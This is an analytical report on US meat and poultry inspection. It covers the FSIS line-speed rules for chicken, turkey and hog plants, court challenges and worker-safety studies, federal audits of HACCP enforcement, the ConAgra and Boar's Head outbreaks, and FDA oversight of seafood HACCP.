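A chicken plant that joins NPIS runs its line much as plants did in the redesigned pilot, with one online inspector just before the chiller and offline inspectors who take samples.

Much of the new paperwork applies to every poultry plant, whether or not it joined NPIS. Each plant must write down how it keeps birds with visible feces out of the chiller and how it stops gut bacteria from spreading during slaughter. It must also test carcasses for microbes before and after chilling, and it chooses which microbes to test for. A plant that joins also sends FSIS a yearly statement that it has a program to monitor employees' work-related health problems.

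FSIS dropped two large parts of its 2012 proposal. The proposal would have replaced several older inspection systems with NPIS, but FSIS's *Modernization of Poultry Slaughter Inspection* (2014) let plants keep the system they had. FSIS had also proposed a limit of 175 chickens a minute. After reading the public comments, it set the limit at 140 because it first wanted to see how more plants coped with the change. The 20 chicken plants from the pilot kept the 175 limit under waivers. In 2018 and 2019, 97 chicken plants were operating under NPIS, and 22 turkey plants operate under it now.

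In a hog plant under NSIS, employees sort the live animals before inspectors examine them, and later trim contamination and defects from the carcasses. Up to three inspectors stay on the line. The 2019 rule also removed the limit of 1,106 hogs an hour for these plants, letting them set their own speeds as long as they maintained "process control". FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System (NSIS)* (2026) defines process control as a food safety system "performing as intended to consistently control hazards".

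### A third of a second

The fastest of the older chicken systems also runs at 140 birds a minute, but it has four online inspectors, so each must look at 35 birds a minute. The times below are 60 seconds divided by each inspector's birds per minute.

| System | Birds a minute | Online inspectors | Seconds per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, chickens | 140 | 4 | 1.71 |
| NPIS, chickens | 140 | 1 | 0.43 |
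| NPIS with a waiver, and the 2026 proposal | 175 | 1 | 0.34 |
| NPIS, turkeys | 55 | 1 | 1.09 |
| 2026 proposal, turkeys | 60 | 1 | 1.00 |

Hog inspectors have more time per carcass. A hog passes every 3.3 seconds at 1,106 an hour and every 2.5 seconds at 1,450, the fastest speed FSIS has allowed in a recent trial.

FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026) defends the shorter inspection time by arguing that employees have already sorted, washed and trimmed the birds, so most will pass. Inspectors who no longer have to direct the trimming do need less time, but they must still catch the birds that the sorters missed, and spotting one takes as long as before. They may also find it harder to stay alert when almost every bird they see is clean.

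It is less clear than FSIS suggests that a third of a second per bird counts as an inspection in the legal sense. It is hard to imagine anyone spending a whole shift giving 175 birds a minute the close, critical attention that the D.C. Circuit required in 2000. Yet the same court upheld the redesigned pilot in 2002, despite sworn statements about even faster lines. Opponents can cite the court's warning that it might rule differently on a permanent regulation. The end of *Chevron* deference may help them less than it seems, because the 2002 ruling did not rely on *Chevron*.

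FSIS says it has shown that its inspectors can do their job at 175 birds per minute. It emphasizes Salmonella results and violation records, which mostly measure how well the plant performs. Measuring what the online inspector contributes would require sending a known number of defective birds down the line at different speeds and counting how many the inspector stops.

### Suits over contamination and suits over injuries

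The consumer group Food & Water Watch and two of its members sued to block NPIS soon after FSIS issued it. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which means a concrete injury or a real threat of one. The members feared food poisoning, so they had to show that NPIS made it substantially more likely than the old system did. In December 2015 the D.C. Circuit held in *Food & Water Watch v. Vilsack* that they had not shown this, so the case ended without a ruling on what "inspection" means. The inspectors' union also sued over the rule, and its suit failed for lack of standing too.

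To challenge NPIS in court, opponents needed good evidence that it was more dangerous than the old system, while FSIS did not have to prove that it was as safe. Such evidence is hard to get because the relevant data come mostly from FSIS and the plants.

In 2020 the Center for Food Safety and other groups challenged the hog rule in a California federal court, arguing in *Center for Food Safety v. Perdue* that FSIS had unlawfully given inspectors' work to company employees. But a separate suit by slaughterhouse workers, who could more easily show how the rule could hurt them, changed the rule.

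The United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), which represents many plant workers, challenged both the cut in inspectors and the end of the speed limit in federal court in Minnesota. When FSIS proposed the rule, it asked for public comments on worker safety. It received many but declined to consider them, saying it had no authority over worker safety. On March 31, 2021, the court held that this was arbitrary. FSIS had long said that it could consider worker safety but not regulate it, and the court found that the agency had not explained its change of position. The court also found it inconsistent that the rule required plants to submit statements about worker safety that FSIS did not intend to evaluate.

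The department's Inspector General had already reported in 2020 that FSIS had not done enough to check whether the injury data in its proposed rule were reliable.

The court struck down only the part of the rule that removed the speed limit. From June 30, 2021, NSIS plants were again limited to 1,106 hogs an hour, but their employees continued to sort carcasses. The ruling gave FSIS a reason to study injuries, but it did not require the agency to show that faster lines were safe for people who eat pork.

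UFCW had also sued over the poultry waivers in July 2020. FSIS asked the court to send the matter back to the agency, and in 2022 the agency began requiring plants with waivers to report on worker safety and take part in a study. The case ended in April 2023, after 49 of the 50 plants with waivers had received new ones on those terms.

### The plants that got waivers

The waivers were supposed to settle whether chicken plants could safely run faster. The National Chicken Council (2026), the trade group for companies that produce more than 95 percent of the country's chicken, had petitioned in 2017 to let NPIS plants run at any speed as long as they kept process control. FSIS refused in January 2018 but offered waivers for speeds of up to 175 birds per minute, and it stopped taking applications in March 2020. By 2024 the plants with waivers produced 33 percent of the country's young chickens.

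To get a waiver from FSIS, a plant needed at least a year under NPIS and had to meet the Salmonella standard for carcasses. It also could not have had an alert over public health violations or a public health enforcement action in the previous 120 days. Once it had the waiver, it had to test for Salmonella at least weekly and for general bacterial counts daily, and share the results with FSIS. FSIS had cited the record of the 20 pilot plants as proof that 175 birds per minute was safe, but only 18 of them qualified when it applied these criteria.

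The council cites FSIS tests from January 2023 to June 2025 as evidence that faster lines do not make chicken less safe. Plants with waivers averaged 4.7 percent positive for Salmonella, while plants without them averaged 9.8 percent. But FSIS had granted waivers partly because plants had little Salmonella, and it could revoke them if plants stopped meeting the standard. Plants with waivers that started out clean enough could have lower rates even if faster lines made contamination somewhat worse.

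Better evidence comes from a study that FSIS commissioned from Louis Anthony Cox, published in 2021. It compared Salmonella results and violation records at different line speeds in all 97 NPIS chicken plants over a year. Faster plants did not do significantly worse. But the study has the same selection problem, and it is weaker evidence about 175 birds a minute than about speeds somewhat above 140, because several plants with waivers ran between 140 and 160. Many factors kept them at those speeds, including the size of the birds, the equipment and the number of trained sorters available. In the council's own survey, 16 plants with waivers averaged 155 birds a minute.

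That survey covered 40 plants over six months in 2016 and 2017. The 20 plants under NPIS did about as well on Salmonella as the 20 under older systems, and inspectors found violations at statistically equivalent rates, although they gave the NPIS plants nearly twice as many checks. These results are mildly reassuring, but the industry collected the data from its own members, and most of the NPIS plants already had waivers.

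The council also notes that salmonellosis cases per million pounds of chicken eaten fell by 9.2 percent from 2017 to 2022. This decline is not evidence about line speed, because people catch Salmonella from many foods. If cases stay flat while Americans eat more chicken, the ratio falls whatever happens in the plants.

In February 2026, FSIS proposed to let every NPIS chicken plant run at 175 birds per minute without a waiver. It called the waiver criteria unnecessary because it had determined that plants can maintain process control at that speed. But it based this determination mostly on plants that had met the criteria. Under the proposal, a plant with a poor Salmonella record could speed up based on results from plants with good records, after reassessing its own HACCP plan.

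FSIS wants to raise the limit for turkeys from 55 to 60 birds a minute, but the evidence for this change is weaker. The recent data come from the single plant that still has a waiver, and the agency acknowledges that they are limited.

### Six hog plants

After the Minnesota ruling, FSIS and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) designed a trial for hog plants. Six NSIS plants, which slaughtered about 19 percent of the country's market hogs in 2024, received waivers in 2022 to run at 1,206 to 1,450 hogs an hour. All six had a clean recent record with FSIS and no OSHA citations in the previous three years.

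FSIS (2026) compared how often inspectors found violations at these plants and at similar large plants under traditional inspection. It covered May 2020 to June 2021, when NSIS plants had no speed limit, and March 2022 to February 2025, during the trial. The table gives the percentage of checks that found a violation.

| What inspectors checked | Traditional, 2020–21 | Trial plants, 2020–21 | Traditional, 2022–25 | Trial plants, 2022–25 |
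|---|---|---|---|---|
| General sanitation | 5.94 | 0.31 | 5.86 | 0.73 |
| Sanitation procedures | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Sanitation monitoring and correction | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| HACCP verification | 1.20 | 0.58 | 1.79 | 0.12 |
| HACCP recordkeeping | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| HACCP monitoring and correction | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The trial plants did better on most measures, but during the trial they did worse on HACCP recordkeeping and on HACCP monitoring and correction, the two that bear most directly on whether a company is following its own plan. The violation rates for those two are tiny, though, and a handful of violations could have produced the difference.

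Inspectors found general sanitation violations eight to 19 times as often at the traditional plants as at the trial plants, a large difference, though FSIS calls the few differences small. The table doesn't show whether the trial plants were cleaner or their inspectors were more lenient.

It also can't isolate the effect of speed, because the two groups differed in their inspection system as well. FSIS had a better comparison available. From the end of June 2021 until the trial began, the court's ruling held the same six plants to 1,106 hogs an hour, which gave FSIS at least eight months of records at a slower speed under the same inspection system. The first of FSIS's two periods ends just before that interval, and the second starts just after it. NSIS plants outside the trial could have served as another control group.

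The six plants' own tests for Salmonella averaged 1.63 percent positive after chilling. FSIS compared this with a national estimate of 1.66 percent from a survey in 2010 and 2011. The two rates are close, but they are more than a decade apart, and the comparison shows only that six well-run plants were about as clean as the average plant had been.

### Speed set by process control

The hog proposal would remove the line speed limit at NSIS plants. The New Republic's *New Trump Rules Will Make Meat Processing a Lot Deadlier* reports that companies have never before set their own line speeds, but NSIS hog plants did so until June 2021. For chickens, FSIS proposed a limit of 175 birds per minute but also asked whether to drop the limit, noting that every European Union country except the Netherlands has none. In the EU, national veterinary authorities assess whether a plant can run faster without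 harming food safety or animal welfare.

Without a speed limit, the inspector in charge of a plant could still slow the line whenever they judged that the plant had lost process control or that the online inspectors could not examine each carcass properly. FSIS says this clarifies existing powers. An inspector can enforce a speed limit by counting carcasses for a minute. Process control is harder to enforce because the company designs the procedures and usually sets the criteria for judging whether they work.

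One example limit that FSIS gives for the hog trial allows up to six Salmonella positives in 55 samples. The trial plants tested weekly, so 55 samples take more than a year to collect. If the share of carcasses with Salmonella at a plant tripled from about 1.7 percent to 5 percent, the plant would have only about a 2 percent chance of exceeding the limit in a set of 55 samples.

Plants that no longer needed a waiver would also leave the program under which they share their Salmonella results with FSIS. This matters less for chickens, because FSIS takes its own samples and says that repeated positives would lead an inspector to slow the line. FSIS dropped its verification testing for hogs after the 2010–2011 survey found so little Salmonella. Hog plants would still have to test for microbes, and inspectors would still check how each plant controls contamination. But the government would not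 routinely measure Salmonella on the carcasses, and an inspector deciding whether a plant had lost control would depend heavily on the company's tests.

Inspectors may also hesitate to slow a line when the decision rests on their own judgment. Slowing it immediately costs the company money, and some inspectors in the 2000 survey already feared that companies would sue them. A fixed speed limit protects inspectors as well as consumers, because inspectors can enforce it without having to defend a judgment.

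### Who gains

The case for faster lines is mainly economic. USDA (2026) announced the proposals as a way to lower food costs. The Meat Institute, the meat packers' trade association, said in *USDA FSIS Line Speed Rules will Improve Affordability of Pork and Poultry* (2026) that it had supported such changes through four administrations. FSIS's middle estimates of the net benefit are $184 million a year for poultry and $253 million for hogs. It estimates that chicken prices could fall by 1.18 to 15.98 percent, a range too wide to be of much use to shoppers.

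Workers could bear much of the harm. According to Mother Jones' *USDA plan to jack up line speeds at meatpacking plants* (2026), UFCW counted more than 22,000 comments against the poultry rule and more than 20,000 against the hog rule. In response, FSIS cites the two studies it commissioned after the lawsuits, both led by University of California researchers and published in January 2025.

The poultry study found that 40 percent of workers had work-related pain, and that workers at plants with faster lines did not report it more often. The risk of muscle and joint disorders depended more closely on the *piece rate*, the number of parts each worker handles in a minute. Plants with faster lines kept piece rates about the same by using more workers or running individual jobs at slower speeds. The hog study followed 574 workers at the six trial plants and found that risk rose with line speed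 at only one of them.

FSIS concluded that limits on line speed do little to protect workers. The lead scientists disagreed and wrote that their results "do not support the Proposed Rule" for either industry. They found that 81 percent of the poultry workers were at high risk of a muscle or joint disorder, according to The New Republic. They advised FSIS not to allow faster lines until plants had reduced that risk.

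Both sides seem to be right about the data. Faster lines need not hurt anyone if the plant hires enough people. The speed limit covers the gutting line, which is highly automated, but every extra bird goes on to rooms where workers cut and debone by hand. Going from 140 to 175 birds a minute is a 25 percent increase, so a plant with 200 cutters would need 50 more, or machines to do their work, to keep the piece rate the same. The council says companies "will simply staff accordingly". The proposals do not require this, and FSIS says it has no authority to require it.

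The council adds that the poultry industry recorded 2.4 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2024, down from 22.7 in 1994. If the records are accurate, that is a real improvement. But few plants had faster lines for most of those 30 years, so an industry-wide rate is weak evidence about the effect of speed. The records also depend on workers' willingness to report injuries. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Line speeds at poultry plants could surge under Trump, spurring safety concern* (2026) quotes the legal director of a Georgia workers' rights group, who says calls about safety violations have fallen drastically since early 2025 because immigrant workers fear drawing attention to themselves.

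FSIS also proposes to end the yearly statements about worker safety. FSIS did not evaluate these statements, so workers would lose little protection. The change may matter more in court, because it would remove the inconsistency that the Minnesota judge criticized.

FSIS's larger legal argument rests on *Seven County*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision about the environmental review of a railway in Utah. The Court held that the agency reviewing the railway did not have to study the effects of other projects that it did not regulate. FSIS reads this as overruling the Minnesota decision, and says it has no duty to consider worker safety at all. That reading is a stretch, because *Seven County* interpreted an environmental statute and concerned harm from projects outside the reviewing agency's control, whereas FSIS itself sets the speed of the line.

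The new speeds were still proposals at the end of May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *USDA Line Speed Plan Tests Guardrails of Worker Safety Agency* (2026). If FSIS finalizes them on its present reasoning, its reading of *Seven County* is an obvious target for a lawsuit. As a fallback, FSIS argues that even if it must consider worker safety, the 2025 studies show that line speed does not affect worker safety. A court that reached this argument would have to weigh it against the public objections of the scientists who ran the studies.

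## Audits of federal oversight in meat and poultry plants

Letting a plant run as fast as its process control allows makes sense only if inspectors can tell when the company's plan has stopped working. Federal auditors from GAO and the Department of Agriculture's own Office of Inspector General (OIG) began to check this less than two years after the first plants adopted HACCP. Unlike the inspectors' union, they had no jobs on the slaughter line to protect, and they could see records that outsiders could not. But they often picked plants because of existing problems, so many of their percentages apply only to the plants they sampled and not to the whole industry.

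### What inspectors thought they could do

Congress ordered the first of these audits. In 1999 GAO visited 32 of the roughly 2,600 plants then under HACCP and read 57 of their plans. Every plan followed the seven principles and had at least one control point for a biological hazard. The auditors did not judge whether the hazard analyses were correct or whether the plants followed their plans.

The auditors studied 28 of the plans in detail. Thirteen left out a hazard on the grounds that the plant's "good manufacturing practices" (ordinary routines such as calibrating equipment) already controlled it. FSIS had disallowed this practice in January 1998 because its inspectors could verify only what was in the HACCP plan. Yet it had told plants to reassess only one of the 13 plans.

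The industry had a reasonable case that a hazard is not "reasonably likely to occur" if a plant's routines already prevent it, and the government's own advisory committee said HACCP should rest on such routines. But one manager told the auditors that his plant had moved several control points out of its HACCP plan because inspectors kept finding violations there. The plant may have run the same checks as before, but inspectors could no longer cite it for missing them.

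GAO also telephoned 161 randomly selected inspectors who had recently taken the HACCP course and asked what it had taught them. FSIS's technical center in Omaha supplied the correct answers.

| Question to inspectors | Correct answer | Right | Wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May you ask a plant to change its HACCP plan? | No | 61% | 21% | 17% |
| How often should you take Salmonella samples once told to start? | Every production day | 65% | 12% | 20% |
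| May you act on contamination that the company's tests found outside its plan? | Yes | 32% | 44% | 21% |

Only 13 percent of inspectors answered all three questions correctly. The responses to the last question are the most worrying, because most inspectors did not know they could act on unfavorable test results from a company's own laboratory. The correct answer to the first question is odd, because an inspector who thought a company's HACCP plan was wrong could not ask the company to fix it and had to refer the matter to the district office.

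Two-thirds of the inspectors said the course had taught them to let the HACCP system work before writing up a violation, while a quarter had learned to write it up at once. The Omaha center said there was no definitive answer. The inspectors' responses, which came from a random sample, support what inspectors told the Government Accountability Project in its much less reliable survey.

Companies were confused too, because FSIS had not said how many violations would close a plant. Managers therefore appealed citations they would once have accepted, and a trade association advised them to. Between June 1998 and September 1999, FSIS decided 1,500 appeals and granted 449, or 30 percent. That figure is rough because the tracking data had gaps. If it is close, either inspectors were writing many faulty citations or their supervisors were granting appeals easily.

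### Plans with no control points

USDA OIG's *Implementation of the Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point System* (2000) covered 15 plants in eight states. The auditors chose both troubled plants and plants with satisfactory records, and brought FSIS technical experts with them. They reviewed 57 HACCP plans and found at least one incomplete plan at 14 of the 15 plants.

At one plant, eight of 20 HACCP plans listed no control points because the plant had concluded that no hazard was reasonably likely. One of the eight covered pork sausage, for which FSIS's model plan has six control points. The plant had failed its first two sets of Salmonella tests. The inspector in charge said she had no problem with the plans, and her colleagues thought they had no authority to question them. Their supervisor had accepted the conclusion that there were no hazards, and the district manager did not know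 about the plans. FSIS already had a form letter giving plants 30 days to justify such plans, but agreed to send it only after the auditors raised the case.

Some of the 15 plants had used HACCP voluntarily before it became compulsory. After the rule took effect, these plants generally cut the number of control points, often to one per plan. I can't think of a better natural experiment on this question, although the auditors did not say how many plants were involved.

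 The inspectors and district officials they spoke to believed that plants shortened their plans to reduce oversight.

The auditors also found that the plants were running more controls than they declared, and that these generally seemed good enough to satisfy the rule. No plant flagrantly broke hygiene standards. The missing control points therefore do not show that the meat was dangerous, but if a plant had let its undeclared controls lapse, its inspectors would have had little to check.

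FSIS required a company to report a test result only if it confirmed a pathogen that made the product illegal to sell. Plants that found generic *E. coli* or Listeria, which can signal that dangerous relatives are present, often tested no further, which spared them from having to report anything. Some plants at first refused to give their testing records to the auditors or FSIS, and handed them over only after long negotiations and on restrictive terms. The government's own samples were also poorly secured in Florida, where investigators found that someone had tampered with them and produced false results.

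Inspector General Viadero (2000) summed up his office's food safety audits in *Report to the Secretary on the Meat and Poultry Inspection Process* and wrote that FSIS had cut its oversight "short of what is prudent and necessary". His auditors wanted to turn the grant of inspection, the permission every plant needs to operate, into a renewable contract that set out what the plant must do and what FSIS may see. FSIS generally agreed with the findings, but it had settled on a specific response to only four of the 20 recommendations when the audit came out.

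The National Food Processors Association responded that HACCP had made food safer, in a statement reproduced in Just Food's *OIG Report "Not a Safety Indicator" for Nation's Meat and Poultry Supply*. The headline is fair, within limits, because an audit of paperwork at 15 plants does not measure how safe the meat is.

### A year without a violation

In 2002 GAO published the most detailed of these audits. It drew on FSIS's reviews and databases and on plants the auditors picked.

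Its best-known figure is that inspectors had failed to record basic defects in HACCP plans at about 91 percent of the plants sampled in three districts. FSIS teams visited randomly chosen plants to compare inspectors' work and found unrecorded defects at 26 of 27 plants in one district, 10 of 14 in another and all 15 in the third, or 51 of 56 in total. The defect was usually a lack of documents to support the hazard analysis. FSIS was supposed to sample at least 40 plants in each district, so the 56 may be only some of the plants the teams saw.

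The auditors assumed that inspectors who recorded no defects in a plan had not noticed any. That is doubtful, because USDA OIG had found inspectors who knew about a plan's defects but were unsure whether they could act on them. Training would help inspectors who cannot recognise a bad plan, but those who recognise one and stay silent need clear authority to act.

GAO found in FSIS's database that 2,776 of 5,057 plants, or 55 percent, had no HACCP violation on record for fiscal year 2001. The share ranged from 38 percent in the Minneapolis district to 66 percent in the Lawrence, Kansas, district. FSIS officials were surprised, and one said that inspectors who found nothing for a year might not understand their job.

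Some of those plants were surely fine. Many American meat plants have fewer than ten employees, and inspectors have less to find in a tiny plant with one simple product. But FSIS had sent special teams to plants it considered risky, and at 43 of them the teams found serious problems in how the plant carried out HACCP. Inspectors had recorded no HACCP violations at ten of those 43 plants in the previous 12 months. One of the ten had skipped its required annual reassessment and kept temperature records that did not show when the readings were taken.

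### Too few people who could judge a plan

Those special teams carried out what FSIS called in-depth verification reviews, which covered the science in a plant's HACCP plan as well as the paperwork. By June 2002 they had reached 57 plants, about 1 percent of the total. Of the 47 plants they reviewed in 2000 and 2001, 42 had an incomplete hazard analysis. FSIS had chosen these plants because of failed tests or similar warnings, so a high rate was to be expected. More surprisingly, 15 of the 47 had not listed the pathogen that prompted the review as a likely hazard. Another plant identified a hazard in its incoming animals but named government inspection as the control.

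FSIS planned to close the gap with consumer safety officers, employees trained in microbiology and statistics who could assess the science behind a HACCP plan. It had 32 in May 2002 and thought it might need 500. Congress had turned down its request in the 2000 budget for money to hire them, and retraining existing staff took longer than expected. An official in the Alameda, California, district said its two officers would need at least four years to cover more than 500 plants.

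The officers were useful where FSIS had them. In one district they reviewed 59 plants, after which FSIS suspended three, threatened 17 with enforcement and told 24 to reassess their plans. FSIS therefore acted at three-quarters of the plants, although the officers had started with those that showed signs of trouble.

The inspectors' union saw a problem beyond the shortage of staff. Its acting chairman, Paul Johnson, told Public Citizen that inspectors had repeatedly asked for training in how to judge a HACCP plan, and that FSIS had replied that this was not the government's role. His account is consistent with the 1999 training course, in which one of 12 modules covered the science.

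### Repeat violations and what followed

To examine how FSIS handled plants that repeatedly broke the rules, GAO read 1,180 noncompliance records from 16 plants. Inspectors had marked 559 of them as repeats of an earlier violation, but they did not agree on what counted as a repeat. Inspectors at one plant linked only violations from the same calendar month, while those at another looked back four years and linked some records to as many as 225 others. One inspector wrote two matching records within two days on 23 occasions, but linked the two records on only one of them.

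Feces on carcasses was the most common repeat violation. One plant received 154 records for it in a year, 109 of them repeats, and FSIS neither withheld nor suspended inspection. An official said that, in the inspector's professional opinion, the findings did not warrant either action. At another plant, with 96 records, district officials said the number was "not out of line" for a large plant and that most of the smears were an eighth to a quarter of an inch across. A busy plant may be unable to avoid every smear, but an agency that considers 96 violations a year normal is not applying a zero-tolerance standard in practice.

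Eleven of the 16 plants had repeated fecal violations, and FSIS had not withheld or suspended inspection at any of them. The sample cannot show how often FSIS punished repeat offenders, because the auditors excluded plants that had been subject to enforcement action and chose the 16 from the 4 percent of plants where inspectors found violations most often. It does show that a plant could have 109 repeat violations in a year without triggering a suspension.

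The regulations required "immediate action" from plants that failed Salmonella tests. But at the 14 plants that failed two sets of tests and then passed a third, an average of 608 days, or 20 months, went by between the first failure and the pass.

| Interval | Average days | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| First failed set to second failed set | 198 | The plant, to fix the problem; FSIS, to sample again |
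| Second failure to in-depth review | 96 | FSIS |
| Review to FSIS's letter listing the defects | 76 | FSIS |
| Letter to the plant's written reply | 37 | The plant |
| Review to the result of the third set | 320 | Both |

(The last interval includes the two before it, and the averages cover slightly different groups of plants.)

FSIS alone was responsible for 172 days of the 608-day average delay, the time it took to visit the plant and then send a letter. The true average was probably longer, because the figure leaves out five plants that failed the third set and others that had not finished it. In a Dallas district case, FSIS took five months to send its letter and then, according to its own officials, did not closely monitor the plant's progress.

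The auditors read 60 case files from three districts on plants that FSIS had suspended over HACCP. FSIS had put 57 of the suspensions in abeyance, 28 of them on the day it issued them, so those plants barely stopped work under what was supposed to be the serious penalty. Of the 30 abeyance cases that closed after the 90-day guidance took effect, one closed within 90 days, and the average was 316 days.

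Slow paperwork accounts for part of that average. District officials said that closing cases was a low priority, so a case could stay open long after the plant had fixed its problem. The auditors generally could not tell whether this had happened, because the files did not record when the plant made its corrections. None of the 30 files set a deadline, which is a fault however fast the plants worked.

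FSIS suspended one plant in the Alameda district three times between October 2000 and January 2002. It lifted the first suspension, for failing to keep HACCP records, the same day. Inspectors caught the same failure five more times before the agency closed the case in September 2001. In December 2001 FSIS suspended the plant over a faulty hazard analysis and poor records, then put the suspension in abeyance after two days. In January 2002 it suspended the plant over its *E. coli* sampling and put that suspension in abeyance after one day. District officials asked headquarters to withdraw inspection permanently, but headquarters said it did not have sufficient cause.

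The Department of Agriculture accepted all the recommendations but called the report's title misleading. It said abeyances in fiscal year 2002 had averaged 105 days, a figure that included sanitation cases and left out cases still open. It also said that by July of that year it had reinstated 13 suspensions that had been held in abeyance, compared with 11 in 2001.

### The ConAgra recall

While the auditors were finishing that report, ConAgra recalled 19.1 million pounds of beef from its plant in Greeley, Colorado, because of *E. coli* O157:H7. More than 45 people in 23 states fell ill and one died, according to a first-person account in Food Safety News.

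USDA OIG's *Food Safety and Inspection Service Oversight of Production Process and Recall* examines FSIS's handling of ConAgra's 2002 beef recall. According to CIDRAP's *FSIS, ConAgra share blame for massive 2002 beef recall*, FSIS had cited the plant many times for feces on carcasses before the recall without taking strong action. Most FSIS inspectors were not competent to evaluate the plant's HACCP plan. Poor records and red tape slowed the recall.

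ConAgra had better information than the inspectors did, since its own tests had found *E. coli*. Fox News' *Audit USDA ignored E. coli warnings* reports that the warnings went back months. An FSIS program exempted ConAgra and some other processors from the agency's own *E. coli* tests, according to Progressive Grocer's *Audit Finds USDA Ignored E-Coli Warnings Prior to ConAgra Recall* (2003). The agency did not end the exemption or have inspectors review company test data systematically until after the recall, although the Inspector General had told it two years earlier that it needed to see every positive result.

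John Munsell, who ran a small grinding plant in Montana, said he had tried to warn FSIS that winter. The agency had found *E. coli* O157:H7 in his ground beef. He blamed meat he had bought from ConAgra and asked for it to be traced back to the supplier, but FSIS concentrated on his plant. In Food Safety News, he describes "four months from hell" that ended when he faxed FSIS a statement he calls a lie, after which he could grind again.

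Munsell had an interest in blaming his supplier, and the later outbreak does not prove where his own contaminated meat came from. But FSIS did change the practice he complained about, and said in August 2002 that it would notify all of a grinder's suppliers as soon as a sample tested positive. A system built on each plant's own plan tends to assign fault for contamination to whichever plant is holding the meat when the government tests it, though a grinder's meat may well have been contaminated before it arrived.

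Swift & Company, which bought the Greeley plant, said it had added a hot-water wash and now held meat until tests came back negative. Its spokesman defended every step of the recall. FSIS's administrator pointed to a fall in the share of samples that tested positive for *E. coli*, from 0.78 percent in 2002 to 0.32 percent in 2003. The decline is encouraging, but ending the exemption may have changed which plants the agency sampled.

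*Inspector General Report Confirms That Meat Inspection Program is Ineffective* (Lovera, 2003) goes too far in treating the audit as proof that HACCP did not protect consumers, since evidence from one plant cannot settle the question for 5,000. According to Marler Clark's *2002 meat recall exposed perilous gaps in safety net*, the department said it lacked the authority to follow some of the recommendations, such as fining companies or making them plan for recalls.

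### From hog plants to Boar's Head

The Inspector General found much the same pattern in hog plants a decade later. The May 2013 audit that criticised FSIS for not evaluating its hog pilot also found 44,128 noncompliance records at 616 plants over four fiscal years, and FSIS had suspended 28 of the plants. Many of those records must have been for minor faults, so the low number of suspensions proves little by itself. The audit's more damaging finding was that some plants stayed open after repeatedly leaving feces on carcasses they had already cleaned.

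GAO's 2025 review of meat and poultry oversight focused mainly on standards. FSIS had paused work on limits for other pathogens while it wrote new Salmonella rules for raw poultry, and the auditors wanted it to assess how the delay affected public health. FSIS withdrew the Salmonella proposal in April 2025.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 61 illnesses and ten deaths in a 2024 Listeria outbreak that investigators traced to liverwurst from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia. The bacterium can grow in a refrigerator and is especially dangerous to older people and pregnant women. Liverwurst is ready to eat, so customers had no reason to cook it. Boar's Head recalled more than seven million pounds of meat, stopped making liverwurst permanently and closed the plant indefinitely. In 2025, FSIS lifted its suspension of the plant, and the company prepared to reopen it.

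Inspectors wrote 69 noncompliance records at the plant in the year before it stopped production, for mold, insects, dripping condensation and meat residue on equipment. FSIS reviewers had already reported major deficiencies there in 2022. Virginia state employees did the daily inspections under an agreement with FSIS, which makes it harder to say who should have acted. In a January 2025 review, FSIS blamed poor sanitation at the plant.

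The agency has since expanded its Listeria testing. *USDA to expand testing at deli counters* (Beach, 2026) describes the latest step, which FSIS plans to phase in between January and March 2027. Each time inspectors sample ready-to-eat meat, they will also swab two surfaces that touch food and two that do not. Until now, specialists have done most of this swabbing, at irregular intervals. If a sample contains the dangerous species of Listeria, FSIS will sequence its genome and compare it with samples from sick people. The agency tried the program in three districts but has not published the results.

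Regular swabs should find hidden Listeria sooner, and they do not depend on what a company puts in its plan. But the Jarratt plant already had many recorded warnings, and FSIS says it will use the swab data to "work with establishments" on corrections. Beach mentions no number of positive results at which the agency would stop a plant.

### Faults in the design and faults in enforcement

The clearest design fault was that the company's plan limited what inspectors checked. This gave plants a reason to declare less in their plans, and some did. More inspectors would not have helped much, because they would have been checking the same short plans. Under HACCP, FSIS could still have set a minimum list of control points for each type of product and required companies to hand over all their test results, while leaving them to run the process.

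FSIS had too few people who could judge a HACCP plan, and Congress shares the blame because it refused the money. The shortage was also foreseeable, since FSIS knew when it wrote the rule that its inspectors lacked the skills. The agency chose not to approve plans in advance, then took years to hire staff who could review them afterwards.

Neither explanation accounts for the repeat violations. Inspectors in those plants recorded the problems, and their superiors had the power to suspend inspection. Part of the difficulty was that FSIS had few penalties between a written record and a stoppage that could cost a company a lot of money. Fines would have helped fill that gap. FSIS had also not decided how many repeat violations were too many, which it could have done without new staff or a new law.

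HACCP may have encouraged inspectors' reluctance to act by teaching them to wait for the company's system to work, but it did not create that reluctance. In the early 1990s, under the old inspection system, FSIS found widespread sanitation problems during surprise visits to plants. No audit compared the two systems, so none can show that FSIS was tougher before 1998.

Oversight failed in different ways in the two outbreaks. At Greeley, the company had test results that FSIS was not systematically reading, and a rule requiring companies to share them might have exposed the danger months earlier. At Jarratt, the government already had records of filthy conditions at the plant, and someone needed to act on them.

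## Audits of seafood HACCP, where inspectors are rarely present

A seafood plant can run for a year or more without a visit from a government inspector. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees fish and most other food apart from meat and poultry, does not station staff in the plants. Its HACCP rule for seafood took effect in December 1997 and required companies to write the same kind of plan as meat packers. But FDA did not set up routine testing like FSIS's checks for Salmonella or require companies to test for bacteria.

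The charge that HACCP handed government oversight to companies fits the seafood industry badly, because the industry had little oversight before HACCP. FDA used to inspect a seafood plant about once every four years. Under HACCP it aimed to visit every year, so companies got both more responsibility and more inspections. Seafood is therefore useful for seeing how company plans fare when the government is mostly absent, but it is a poor test of what HACCP does by itself, because inspections also increased.

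### What FDA checks

GAO's *Federal Oversight of Seafood Does Not Sufficiently Protect Consumers* (2001) describes a typical visit. The inspector arrives unannounced, looks over the plant and picks one or two products, preferably risky ones such as cooked shrimp or vacuum-packed fish. The inspector reads the HACCP plan and the logs and, ideally, watches workers make the product. FDA publishes a guide to the hazards of each species, but companies do not have to follow it.

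The rule required a written plan but not a written hazard analysis, and FDA did not review plans before companies used them. Canada and Chile required both. If a tuna plant's plan left out a likely hazard, an American inspector might find no record of why. Chilean officials told GAO they wanted to see that reasoning.

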